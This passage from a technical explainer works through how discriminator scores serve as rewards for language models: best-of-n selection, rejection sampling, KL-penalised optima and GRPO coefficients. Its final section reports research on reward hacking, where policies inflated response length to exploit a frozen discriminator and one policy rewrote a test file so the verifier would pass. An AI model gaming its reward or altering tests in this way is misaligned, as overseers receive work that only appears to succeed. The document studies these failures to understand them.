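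This freedom to choose the reward applies only to the final score of a whole response. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier that can output a D for every token, and average the logits over the response. If one response has two tokens with a D of 0.5 each, and another has tokens with 0.9 and 0.2, the second scores higher when D is averaged (0.55 against 0.50) but lower when log D is averaged (−0.86 against −0.69). The choice of reward can therefore change which response is selected when the discriminator scores tokens.

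### The distribution that best-of-n produces

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-n returns a particular response, assuming that no two responses have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from π_ref scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the cases in which all of them score lower leaves the cases in which y comes out on top:

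π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

In the running example, best-of-n returns B only if all n draws are B, which happens with probability 0.8ⁿ, so it returns A with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The table also shows how far the resulting distribution is from the reference policy, next to an upper bound explained below.

| n | Chance of returning A | KL from π_ref (nats) | Upper bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
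| 4 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 1.09 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 1.44 | 1.84 |

The demonstrators answer A 80% of the time, so best-of-4 picks A too rarely and best-of-16 picks it too often. Best-of-7 comes close, but only by coincidence, and a developer who doesn't know μ can't tell that 7 is the right number.

No single n would be right for every response. The rare response from earlier makes up one in 1,000 demonstrations but only one in 100,000 policy outputs. Best-of-7 returns it about seven times in 100,000, which is far too seldom. Best-of-n returns it at the demonstrators' rate when n is about 100, but by then B has practically disappeared. With a million samples, best-of-n would return it almost every time, because it has the highest density ratio.

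Selection can also overshoot in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, the policy answers A 95% of the time and a new ideal discriminator favours B. Best-of-16 would then return B 56% of the time, although B makes up only 20% of the demonstrations.

Getting A every time may be fine for a developer who needs one good answer, provided that A is more common among the demonstrations because it is better. But the outputs lose the variety of the demonstrations, which is a problem for a developer who wants it.

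### How far selection can move the output

The upper bound in the table comes from a short calculation. Line up all possible responses from the lowest score to the highest, and give each a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability. Sampling a response then amounts to drawing a random number u between 0 and 1, and best-of-n keeps the largest of n such numbers. The largest has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its KL divergence from a single draw is

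∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n−1)/n

Many papers used this formula as the exact divergence between the best-of-n output and the reference policy. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound:

KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π_ref) ≤ log n − (n−1)/n

The calculation treats every u as a different response, but a real policy can give the same response twice. Merging many values of u into one response can only lower the divergence. In the running example, the formula keeps growing with n, while the true divergence never exceeds log 5 (about 1.61 nats), its value when the output is always A.

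For n = 16, the bound is about 1.84 nats. It's nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to produce the same response twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the gap between the bound and the true divergence is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With 16 samples and no response likelier than one in 100,000, that gap is below 0.005 nats. Responses are this improbable when answers are long and open-ended, but often not when they are short and factual. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami et al. found the bound loose even at around 20 samples.

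The bound holds for any score, even a bad one. Best-of-n also can't make any response more than n times as likely as it is under the policy, so a response that the policy gives once in a million appears at most 16 times in a million under best-of-16. This gives some protection against a discriminator that wrongly favours rare responses, but not against one that wrongly favours common ones. If half of a policy's responses are padded and the discriminator scores padding highly, 16 samples will almost always include a padded one. As with any learned reward, the score's errors are more likely to determine which response is picked when n is larger.

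Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected response beats a fresh sample from the reference policy at most n/(n+1) of the time, counting ties as half a win. The fresh sample is one of n+1 draws from the same policy, so its chance of scoring highest is 1/(n+1). For n = 16 the limit is about 94%. In their small worked examples, best-of-n came close to the highest win rate possible at the same divergence. But a win here means only a higher score, and a person or another model may prefer the other response.

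### Rejection sampling reaches the target

Unlike best-of-n selection, rejection sampling reproduces the distribution of the demonstrations, μ. It draws a response y from π_ref and accepts it with probability w(y)/M, where w(y) = μ(y)/π_ref(y) is the density ratio and M is its largest value over all responses. If it rejects y, it draws again.

In the running example, A has a ratio of 4 and B a ratio of 1/4, so M is 4. The rule always accepts A and accepts B one time in 16. A single draw produces an accepted A with probability 0.2 and an accepted B with probability 0.8/16 = 0.05. A's share of the accepted responses is 0.2/0.25, which is exactly 0.8. Each draw is accepted with probability 0.25, so the procedure needs four draws on average. Best-of-4 also uses four draws, but it returns A only 59% of the time.

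Rejection sampling depends on the size of the ratios, so it needs a calibrated discriminator. With an ideal D trained on equal numbers of demonstrations and policy outputs, the ratio is D/(1−D). The overconfident discriminator that doubled every logit would give ratios of 16 and 1/16. Rejection sampling would then accept only one in 256 draws of B, and A's share would rise from 0.80 to 0.98. Best-of-n would be unaffected because doubling the logits doesn't change their order.

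The other difficulty is the number of draws, which averages M. Adding the rare response, with its ratio of 100, raises that average from four to 100. The ratio for a long text is a product over its tokens and can be very large, and a developer seldom knows the largest ratio. Best-of-n uses a fixed number of draws, which probably explains much of its appeal.

The literature uses the term "rejection sampling" loosely. Beirami and colleagues call best-of-n "a form of rejection sampling" and compare it with rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing until a response reaches a chosen score. With the threshold between the scores of A and B, rewind-and-repeat would return A every time, after five draws on average, so it wouldn't match the demonstrators' 80% either.

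### Separating two sources is easier than ranking one source's samples

All of this assumes that the discriminator ranks the candidates sensibly. Wiliński and colleagues tested this with their adult and child discriminators, which distinguish GPT-5.1's demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's responses. Each was fitted on 1,600 demonstrations. For each audience, they generated 16 GPT-OSS-20B responses to each of 400 new prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the highest-scoring response with a random one of the other 15. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and a change of verdict counted as a tie.

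| Audience | Held-out AUC | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.833 | 185 | 157 | 58 | 54.1% | 48.8–59.3% |
| Children | 0.910 | 198 | 118 | 84 | 62.7% | 57.2–67.8% |
| Both | 0.875 | 383 | 275 | 142 | 58.2% | 54.4–61.9% |

The discriminators were good at telling GPT-5.1 from GPT-OSS-20B, but selecting responses by their scores helped only modestly. The discriminator always scores the selected response at least as high as the one it is compared with. Gemini agreed with that ranking in 383 (58%) of the 658 cases where it gave a consistent verdict. For adults, the interval includes 50%, so the test doesn't establish a benefit for them.

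The reason is that AUC measures a different task. It compares a demonstration with a policy output, so any typical difference between the two writers helps, whereas best-of-n compares several outputs of one writer on one prompt. If every GPT-5.1 response began with a greeting and no GPT-OSS-20B response did, a discriminator that only detected greetings would have an AUC of 1 but give all 16 candidates the same score. PARED's eight numbers don't show whether a response contains a greeting, but a typical length or mix of topics could have the same effect.

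The AUC of only 0.676 when GPT-5.1 wrote both groups of responses suggests that differences of this kind mattered a lot. So does the AUC of 0.873 for a single classifier that didn't know the intended audience, which was practically the same as for the two separate discriminators. If the discriminators had depended heavily on what makes an answer suitable for a child rather than an adult, withholding the audience should have lowered the AUC more.

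Wiliński and colleagues offer another explanation. They looked through the candidates, found little variety among them, and think this probably left selection with little to improve. It's plausible, since no score can help if all 16 responses are nearly the same. They had tried to create variety by using eight versions of each prompt, with two samples from each, at temperatures between 0.85 and 1.05. (The candidates were therefore not independent draws from one policy, as the 1.84-nat bound assumes.)

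Low variety is probably not the only explanation, though. Gemini chose the same response in both orders in 82% of the comparisons, so its choice usually depended on some difference between the two responses. Those differences may have been trivial, but if they were differences in quality, some candidates were better and the discriminator often failed to give them the highest score. Candidates with the same helpfulness and harmlessness ratings can differ in score only through their length and topics, which may have little to do with the differences that affected Gemini's choices.

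To get this modest gain, the developer has to generate 16 responses per prompt and run a 27-billion-parameter model twice on each one to rate it, which makes 32 extra calls.

### Choosing what the discriminator learns to separate

If the discriminator mainly learns who wrote a response, one remedy is to train it on responses from two closely related writers. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) first fine-tuned a model on demonstrations by GPT-4. They then trained a discriminator with the fine-tuned model's outputs, rather than the demonstrations, as positives and the original model's outputs as negatives. They used this discriminator, without ever refitting it, to pick the best of n samples from the fine-tuned model.

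Sun and van der Schaar reasoned that GPT-4 has habits, such as using particular verbs or formats, that a smaller model doesn't share, and that a discriminator can learn to detect these habits instead of quality. They expected the problem to be worst when the discriminator is trained to tell GPT-4's demonstrations from the fine-tuned model's outputs, because fine-tuning has already removed much of the difference in quality and the habits remain. The fine-tuned model and the original differ only by fine-tuning, so the differences between their outputs should mostly reflect what the model learned from the demonstrations.

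They compared the possible training sets on the task of replying harmlessly to conversations. The policy was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, limited to 48 tokens per reply. The table shows how often the selected reply beat a single deterministic reply, according to a separate, public reward model that they treated as the true measure.

| Positives | Negatives | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
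| Fine-tuned model's outputs | Original model's outputs | 59.4% | 75.2% | 80.5% |
| Demonstrations | Original model's outputs | 40.1% | 31.1% | 19.3% |
| Demonstrations | Fine-tuned model's outputs | 39.9% | 28.4% | 16.7% |
| Replies that people preferred | Replies that people rejected | 56.5% | 71.0% | 73.5% |

When the discriminators were trained with demonstrations as positives, selecting by their scores lowered the win rate, and more samples lowered it further. If the scores had only reflected features irrelevant to quality, the win rate would have stayed roughly the same, so they must have been higher for outputs with some feature that the separate reward model rated poorly. This may be partly because the reward model rated the demonstrations slightly lower on average than the fine-tuned policy's own outputs (1.704 against 1.785), so resembling GPT-4 was no advantage by this measure.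 But that can't explain the whole decline, because the best of 50 samples by the demonstration-against-original discriminator averaged only 1.330, well below the demonstrations.

The version with the fine-tuned model's outputs as positives averaged 2.333 at n = 50, well above the demonstrations. This is possible because the method isn't designed to match them. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.6. The ideal discriminator gives A the higher score because A became more common, so best-of-4 from the fine-tuned model returns A 97% of the time. The demonstrators' rate of 80% doesn't affect this result. Selection shifts the outputs further in the direction that fine-tuning moved them, which helps if that direction was an improvement but would also exaggerate any bad behaviour that fine-tuning introduced.

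Since both models are available, the ideal logit can be computed without a discriminator, as log π_SFT(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), where π_SFT is the fine-tuned model and π₀ the original. Sun and van der Schaar tried this score and got a win rate of 83.5% at n = 50, compared with 80.5% for the discriminator, though the difference is about as large as the uncertainty they report. Computing this score requires keeping two or three language models in memory.

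Exact probabilities don't always rank answers usefully. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) studied a method that samples several answers and weights them by a teacher model's probabilities, without a discriminator. In eleven measurements, correct answers' share of the weight was within half a percentage point of their share of the samples, so the weights didn't help identify which finished answers were correct.

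Sun and van der Schaar also had GPT-4 judge the selected replies. Against the fine-tuned policy without selection, their method won 67.7% of comparisons on the harmlessness task and lost 17.6%. On a helpfulness task, which used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it won 93.2% and lost 2.9%. Against selection by a preference reward model, it won 42.2% and lost 22.7% on harmlessness, but won 31.8% and lost 38.3% on helpfulness. GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own.

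The paper describes this as a test at about 10 nats from the fine-tuned policy, but that can't be right for best-of-n at any sample size it mentions. At n = 1,000, the upper bound on the KL divergence is 5.9 nats, and a bound of 10 nats would require roughly 60,000 samples per prompt.

Fanconi and colleagues kept the demonstrations but changed the labels. Their positives include the policy's own reasoning when it reaches the same answer as the expert's. Their negatives include expert reasoning with inserted errors and policy reasoning that reaches a different answer. Both groups now contain text by both writers, so recognising the writer is much less useful. Choosing among 16 samples with the resulting score raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points across tests of arithmetic, science and medicine. The gain can't all be due to learning what expert reasoning looks like, because when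 a question has one correct answer, comparing the policy's answer with the expert's is much like checking it against an answer key. Fanconi and colleagues nonetheless count this as learning without a verifier.

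## What does KL-regularised training do with a fixed score?

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores. Training under a KL penalty also uses their sizes, and if the discriminator stays frozen, a short formula gives the exact policy that training aims for. (If the developer refits the discriminator, this target moves as the policy changes.)

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, training maximises

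J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Now define another distribution by multiplying each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r(y)/β):

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Substituting this into J(π) cancels the terms with π_ref and leaves

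J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

In the first example of a KL penalty, the reference policy gave A and B equal probability, and the reward was 1 for A and 0 for B. With β = 1, the formula gives A a probability of e/(e + 1), about 0.73. The objective is then 0.62, higher than for any of the three policies compared in that example (0.50, 0.53 and 0.31).

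π* depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt has no effect, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z. The unknown constant c(x) in a pairwise discriminator's score therefore doesn't affect π*. Since π* multiplies the reference probabilities, it gives zero probability to any response that the reference policy never gives.

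The formula is older than its use with language models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), by Korbak and colleagues, connected it to the control-as-inference framework. In their reading, π_ref is a prior distribution, the reward supplies the evidence, and π* is the posterior. A large β weakens the evidence, so the posterior stays close to the prior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states.

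*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) distinguishes two KL divergences in this reading that are easy to confuse: the penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), and the divergence that training as a whole minimises, KL(π‖π*). The penalty alone would keep the policy where it started. The penalty and the reward together determine a different distribution, π*, and training moves the policy towards it.

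### With the logit, β = 1 recovers the demonstrations

Suppose the discriminator is ideal and all its negatives came from the reference policy. Its logit is then log(μ(y)/π_ref(y)), and using the logit as the reward gives

π* ∝ π_ref^(1−1/β) · μ^(1/β)

The symbol ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1". *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent formula for a method in which a language model learns to distinguish human responses from those of its previous version. The previous version is also the reference policy, and each round replaces it with the new one.

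At β = 1, the exponent on π_ref is zero and the optimum is μ. Above 1, both exponents are positive and the optimum lies between the reference policy and the demonstrations. Below 1, the exponent on π_ref is negative, so the more often the reference policy gave a response, the less likely that response is under the optimum.

In the running example, μ = (0.8, 0.2) and π_ref = (0.2, 0.8), so the formula gives these results:

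| β | Chance of A at the optimum | KL from π_ref (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.985 | 1.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.9999 | 1.61 |

For β = 0.5, the density ratios of 4 and 1/4 become 16 and 1/16. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 3.2 for A and 0.05 for B, a ratio of 64 to 1.

Overshooting can also favour a rare response over A. When the formula is applied to all three responses, the rare one with a density ratio of 100 gets a share of 0.1% at β = 1, the same as among the demonstrations. Its share grows to 3% at β = 0.5 and 95% at β = 0.25. As β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the response with the highest density ratio, however rare it is among the demonstrations. Best-of-n does the same when n is very large.

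### What the result depends on

Training with β = 1 recovers μ only if the discriminator is calibrated. When an overconfident discriminator doubled every logit, best-of-n still picked the same response, but here doubling the logits is equivalent to halving β. A developer who sets β to 1 gets the optimum for β = 0.5, which gives A a probability of 98.5%. If the discriminator instead halves every logit, the result is the optimum for β = 2, which gives A a probability of 50%.

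The optimum also depends on the negatives. If they came from a distribution ν, the optimum at β = 1 is proportional to π_ref·μ/ν, which equals μ only when ν is the reference policy. With the mixed negatives from earlier, (0.35, 0.65), A would have a probability of 65% instead of 80%.

A feature map changes the result in a more useful way. Let q_μ(z) and q_ref(z) be the probabilities of the feature values z among the demonstrations and the reference policy's responses. An ideal discriminator that receives only z gives

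π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (q_μ(z)/q_ref(z))^(1/β)

At β = 1, the features have the same distribution as in the demonstrations. Among responses with the same features, the relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference policy. If the only feature were length, the optimum would match the demonstrators' lengths and otherwise write 300-token responses just as the reference policy writes them. (These results about negatives and feature maps are simple substitutions into the general formula rather than claims from the papers.)

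### The same formula without reinforcement learning

Six years before PARED and VARL, Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, built a text generator directly from the β = 1 case. They kept a language model P_LM fixed and defined a new distribution:

P(y) ∝ P_LM(y)·exp(−E(y))

E is called an energy, and a lower energy makes a text more likely. They trained E as a classifier that separates human text from the language model's text, so −E is the discriminator's logit. They showed that with unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, P equals the distribution of human text, provided that the language model can produce everything people write. "Residual" refers to the classifier's correction of the language model's errors. A companion paper, *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020), first measured how reliably a discriminator can tell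 real text from generated text, then interpreted the same discriminators as energies.

Deng and colleagues approximated sampling from P without training a policy to match it. They drew n continuations from the language model and picked one with probability proportional to exp(−E). The distribution of the chosen continuation approaches P as n grows. In the running example, this procedure returns A 52% of the time with four samples and 75% with sixteen, and the rate rises towards 80% as n grows. Best-of-16 returned A 97% of the time.

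They tested the method on news articles and books, giving the model 120 tokens and having it write the next 40. Human judges preferred the results to those of the baseline models. This is evidence that a discriminator's logit can improve text when used at β = 1, though the continuations were short and the models were much weaker than today's. Each output takes as much computation as with best-of-n, whereas training a policy on the score moves that computation into the training run.

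### Other rewards have other optima

PARED uses log D instead of the logit. Since exp(log D/β) is D^(1/β), the optimum becomes

π* ∝ π_ref · D^(1/β)

Wiliński and colleagues note that the KL penalty limits the distribution-matching interpretation of their reward, but they don't derive this optimum. In the running example, D is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. At β = 1, multiplying each reference probability by D gives 0.2·0.8 for A and 0.8·0.2 for B. Both equal 0.16, so A gets only 50%. The table's values for the other rewards also come from substitution, not from a published result.

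| Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | A at β = 2 | A at β = 1 | A at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit | μ | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.985 |
| −log(1−D) | (μ + π_ref)/2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| log D | ∝ μ·π_ref/(μ + π_ref) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| D | ∝ π_ref·exp(D) | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

When the reward is −log(1−D) and β = 1, the optimal policy is an equal mixture of the demonstration distribution and the reference policy. A reward of log D generally gives a different compromise between them, although the two optimal policies coincide in this example.

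Setting β = 0.5 corrects log D in the table's example only because the example has two responses, and some β will always produce a given split between two. With the rare response included, log D at β = 0.5 still gives A and B about the right shares, but the rare response gets 6 in 100,000 instead of 100 in 100,000. Log D can't rise above zero, so it barely distinguishes a density ratio of 100 from one of 1,000, and no single β corrects this for every response.

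All four averages in the earlier table of divergences were highest when the policy matched the demonstrations. That result assumed no KL penalty and an ideal discriminator that adjusts to the policy. With a frozen discriminator and a KL penalty, the optimal policy is μ only when the reward is the logit and β = 1.

### One training step

The formula gives the destination but not how training gets there. PARED, VARL and persistent-negative distillation, the method of Ma and colleagues, all use GRPO. A training step begins with a batch of prompts. The current policy writes a group of responses to each one, eight in Ma's experiments, and the discriminator scores them. Ma and colleagues then convert each score Rᵢ into an advantage:

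Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / (s + ε)

R̄ is the group's average score, s is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a group contains two As and six Bs and the reward is the logit. Each A scores 1.39 and each B scores −1.39, so the average is −0.69 and the standard deviation is 1.20. Each A gets an advantage of 1.73 and each B gets −0.58.

The update raises the probability of the tokens in each A and lowers the probability of those in each B, in proportion to the advantages. Every token in a response gets the same advantage because the discriminator scored the response as a whole. The objective also includes the KL penalty, which measures how far the current policy's token probabilities are from those of a frozen copy of the reference policy. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction per batch. The updated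 policy then generates new responses for the next step. Damani and colleagues use 128 prompts and 1,024 responses per step, make a single update, and discard the responses.

If every response in a group has the same score, all the advantages are zero and the discriminator's score has no effect on the update. At the start of the running example, the policy answers B 80% of the time, so this happens in about 17% of groups of eight. A response also has to be sampled before its own score can raise its probability. VARL goes through its prompts once, so it samples only eight responses per prompt. The rare response, with a probability of one in 100,000, would almost certainly not be among them. The optimum for a small β may consist almost entirely of that response, but a real training run would have little chance of finding it. By contrast, a habit that affects many responses, such as writing longer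 answers, appears in almost every group.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does to β

The division removes the size of the gap between A and B, so doubling every logit wouldn't change the advantages. An overconfident discriminator therefore no longer has the same effect as a smaller β.

GRPO divides the reward r by s, but it doesn't divide the KL penalty, which is a separate term. Balancing r/s against β·KL is the same as balancing r against β·s·KL, so the effective coefficient is β·s. If the group is sampled from the reference policy, s averages about 1.11 for the logit and 0.24 for D, so β = 1 gives effective coefficients of about 1.11 and 0.24 respectively.

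The effective coefficient also changes during training. Once the policy answers A 98.5% of the time, the standard deviation of the logit is only 0.34, and the penalty has less than a third of its original weight relative to the reward. The coefficient varies between prompts too. A group of nearly identical responses has a small s, so dividing by it can turn a trivial difference in score into a large advantage.

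The closed-form optimum then no longer describes where training stops. For a policy that answers A with probability p, the gap between the two scores is 1/√(p(1−p)) standard deviations, whatever the reward. The KL penalty pulls the policy back toward its starting point with a strength of β times the change in the log-odds of A since the start. In the running example, with very large groups and β = 1, the calculated balance point is p ≈ 0.68, compared with 0.80 for the closed-form optimum. Small groups would give a different result.

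VARL leaves out the division, so β has a fixed meaning. At β = 0.001, one nat of drift lowers the objective as much as a fall of 0.001 in the average reward.

### The coefficients that developers use

The settings that the three methods use are far from β = 1.

| Method | Reward | β | Learning rate | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARED | log D | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | 1,250 |
| Persistent-negative distillation | pairwise score | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 748 |
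| VARL, stories | D if the verifier accepts, else 0 | 0.001 | 5·10⁻⁷ | about 195 |
| VARL, bug fixing | D if the verifier accepts, else 0 | 0 | 5·10⁻⁷ | about 170 |
| VARL, arithmetic puzzles | D if the verifier accepts, else 0 | 0 | 5·10⁻⁷ | about 115 |

The step counts for VARL are the number of training examples divided by 128, and its first 20 steps train only the discriminator. The learning rates aren't directly comparable because Wiliński and colleagues train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that usually needs a higher rate than training the whole model.

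None of these papers derives β from a target distribution. Damani and colleagues added the penalty when training on stories because the Llama models they used for that task didn't train stably without it. At β = 0, nothing in the objective limits drift, and the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward.

The non-zero coefficients are weak, as a rough calculation shows. The demonstrators give B one time in five. If the scores in the running example stay fixed and GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the optimum with log D and β = 0.01 gives B about once in 10⁶⁰ responses. With D and β = 0.001, it gives B about once in 10²⁶⁰, assuming that the verifier accepts both answers. With the pairwise score and β = 0.001, it gives B about once in 10¹²⁰³.

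At β = 0.001, raising the average D from 0.8 to 0.9 offsets the penalty for 100 nats of divergence from the reference policy. By comparison, best-of-n with a million samples diverges from the reference policy by at most 12.8 nats.

The gap may be smaller for real text, where density ratios can be very large. If the reference policy gave every token of a 500-token response 10% less probability than the demonstrators do, the ideal logit would be about 53. Trained discriminators may well output much smaller logits, since a logit of 4.6 already means 99% certainty. If a discriminator compresses its logits by a factor of ten, β = 0.1 would be the right setting for matching μ. This could justify some reduction in β, but the argument applies poorly to PARED, whose discriminator receives only eight numbers per response. Nobody seems to have chosen β by measuring the compression.

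### What stops the policy, if not the penalty

These policies can't have reached such extreme optima in a few hundred or a thousand steps. The number of steps and the learning rate must therefore do much of the limiting, and the logit makes it possible to work out how little the penalty contributes. Consider the moment when a policy matches the demonstrations exactly. The reward for a response is log(μ/π_ref), and the penalty for that response is β·log(μ/π_ref). The penalty cancels a fraction β of the reward, which is 1% at β = 0.01 and 0.1% at β = 0.001. The policy passes through μ with almost the full push of the reward still behind it. (The papers don't make this calculation, and it leaves out the division by the standard deviation.)

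The policy does slow down, but for a different reason. As A becomes common, B becomes too rare in the samples to provide much contrast. With no penalty and plain gradient steps of a fixed size on the log-odds of A, raising A's probability from 20% to 98.5% takes about six times as many steps as raising it from 20% to 80%. Reaching 99.9% takes about 78 times as many. A penalty with β = 0.01 would hardly change these numbers. A developer who stops at the right moment therefore gets a policy close to μ, but training six times as long nearly eliminates B. Real training adjusts billions of shared weights with a more complicated optimiser, so these multiples won't carry over, but the result probably still depends on when training stops.

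Earlier experience with RLHF is consistent with this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) states that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has drifted a chosen number of nats from its starting point. Early stopping is also more practical because a developer can measure the drift directly instead of guessing which β will produce it.

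A small β also magnifies the discriminator's errors. If the reward for one response is too high by 0.05, the optimum multiplies that response's odds by exp(0.05/β). This factor is 1.05 at β = 1, 148 at β = 0.01, and about 5·10²¹ at β = 0.001. With log D as the reward and β = 0.01, a response with D = 0.52 gains a factor of 50 over one with D = 0.50, though that difference in D could easily be noise in the fit.

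## How do models exploit the score, and what do refitting and restricted inputs change?

A small β lets errors in the discriminator dominate training, and the most common error in experiments concerns length. Wiliński and colleagues studied it by training the same model twice with PARED. They started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model already fine-tuned on GPT-5.1's demonstrations. In one run they kept the discriminator frozen, and in the other they refitted it throughout training on the policy's recent responses. Both runs used the same eight features, 4,000 demonstrations and training settings.

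### A frozen discriminator that rewarded length

The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. With the frozen discriminator, the policy's outputs averaged 574 tokens in the first 50 steps and 1,480 in the last 50. With refitting, the average rose only from 553 to 648.

The frozen discriminator's AUC on held-out responses fell to 0.076, so a random demonstration outscored a random policy output less than 8% of the time. With refitting, the AUC ended near 0.54. An AUC far below 0.5 is a useful warning sign, because a policy that matched the demonstrations would only bring it down to 0.5.

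PARED's discriminator is small enough that its coefficients show where the reward came from. The table gives the frozen discriminator's length terms, where length is the number of tokens divided by 2,048 and the two ratings are divided by 10.

| Term in the logit | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| length | +2.57 | +3.75 |
| length squared | +2.75 | +0.88 |
| length × helpfulness | −1.78 | −4.52 |
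| length × harmlessness | +2.68 | +4.32 |

If a response rated 8 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness grows from 532 to 1,480 tokens with its ratings unchanged, the logit rises by about 2.9 for adults and 2.3 for children, leaving out the interactions between length and topics. If D was 0.5 before, it becomes about 0.95 for adults and 0.91 for children. Because the squared terms are positive, the score does not start to fall as such a response gets even longer.

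The discriminator learned to reward length even though the fine-tuned policy already wrote slightly longer responses than the demonstrators. Wiliński and colleagues don't explain this, but a possible reason is that the first discriminator could barely distinguish the policy's responses from the demonstrations. Its AUC was only 0.522 at the start of the refitted run, and both runs obtained their first discriminator in the same way. Fine-tuning had removed most of the differences that the eight features can measure, so the regression probably fitted its coefficients to small leftover differences and noise. Its negatives also included few very long policy outputs, so little in the training data would have taught it to score such responses low.

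A second pair of runs fits this explanation. They started from the original instruct model, before fine-tuning on the demonstrations. At that point the AUC was 0.831, and the discriminator had real differences to learn. The frozen run didn't show the same runaway growth in length. When it ended, the policy's lengths would have had to shift by an average of about 90 tokens for adults and 50 for children to match the demonstrators'. After the frozen run from the fine-tuned model, those figures were about 950 and 990.

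Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the final policies with the original instruct model. The table gives their win rates and the win rates from runs where the discriminator didn't receive length as an input.

| Starting point | Length among the features | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | no | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Instruct model | yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
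| Instruct model | no | 83.2% | 84.6% |

The fine-tuned model won 79.0% of these comparisons before any reinforcement learning, so training against the frozen discriminator undid most of the gain from fine-tuning. The policy trained with the refitted discriminator beat the one trained with the frozen discriminator in 84.2% of direct comparisons. When training started from the instruct model instead, the figure was 53.4%, with an interval that includes 50%.

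When the discriminator didn't receive length as an input, refitting it hardly changed the win rate. A developer who knew in advance that length was the problem could have removed that one feature, kept the discriminator frozen and got nearly the same result. The rows with and without length come from separate rounds of judging, so the gap between 72.1% and 84.6% for the instruct model isn't a controlled comparison. If the gap is real, it may partly reflect how Gemini judges answers, because language models used as judges can rate longer answers more highly, and a discriminator that doesn't receive length can't stop a policy from writing them.

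Ye and colleagues, who developed GAD, saw the same failure when their discriminator read the full text. They fine-tuned a student on GPT-5-Chat's answers for one epoch, trained a discriminator on that student's outputs for two more epochs, and used the frozen discriminator as the reward. After about 300 steps the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's average on their main test set is 329. When they trained the discriminator alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps, and they report no sign of reward hacking.

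That last claim seems a little generous. On the same test set, responses from Ye and colleagues' five students averaged 372 to 439 tokens after training with the updated discriminator, 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's. They had averaged 322 to 345 tokens before training, and 318 to 329 after fine-tuning alone. Ye and colleagues also chose which checkpoints to report partly by whether the response length was acceptable. Responses from PARED's refitted policy were also too long, ending up 22% longer than the demonstrations. Refitting stopped the runaway growth in both studies but didn't bring the responses back to the right length.

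### Why refitting helps

An exploit makes the policy's outputs easier to recognise. For example, if the policy writes 900-token answers and the demonstrators write 500-token ones, a discriminator trained on the new outputs learns to score long responses lower. The more often the policy uses an exploit, the more negative examples contain it, but a frozen discriminator is not trained on those examples.

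Damani and colleagues recorded this correction during training. In their arithmetic puzzles, called Countdown-Code, the model must return a solution file and an unchanged test file, and the verifier runs the returned test on the solution. The model can therefore pass by rewriting the test. Around step 30, VARL's policy began rewriting the test more often, but the rate then fell back to almost zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise altered tests as the policy's work, so rewriting them no longer earned a reward.

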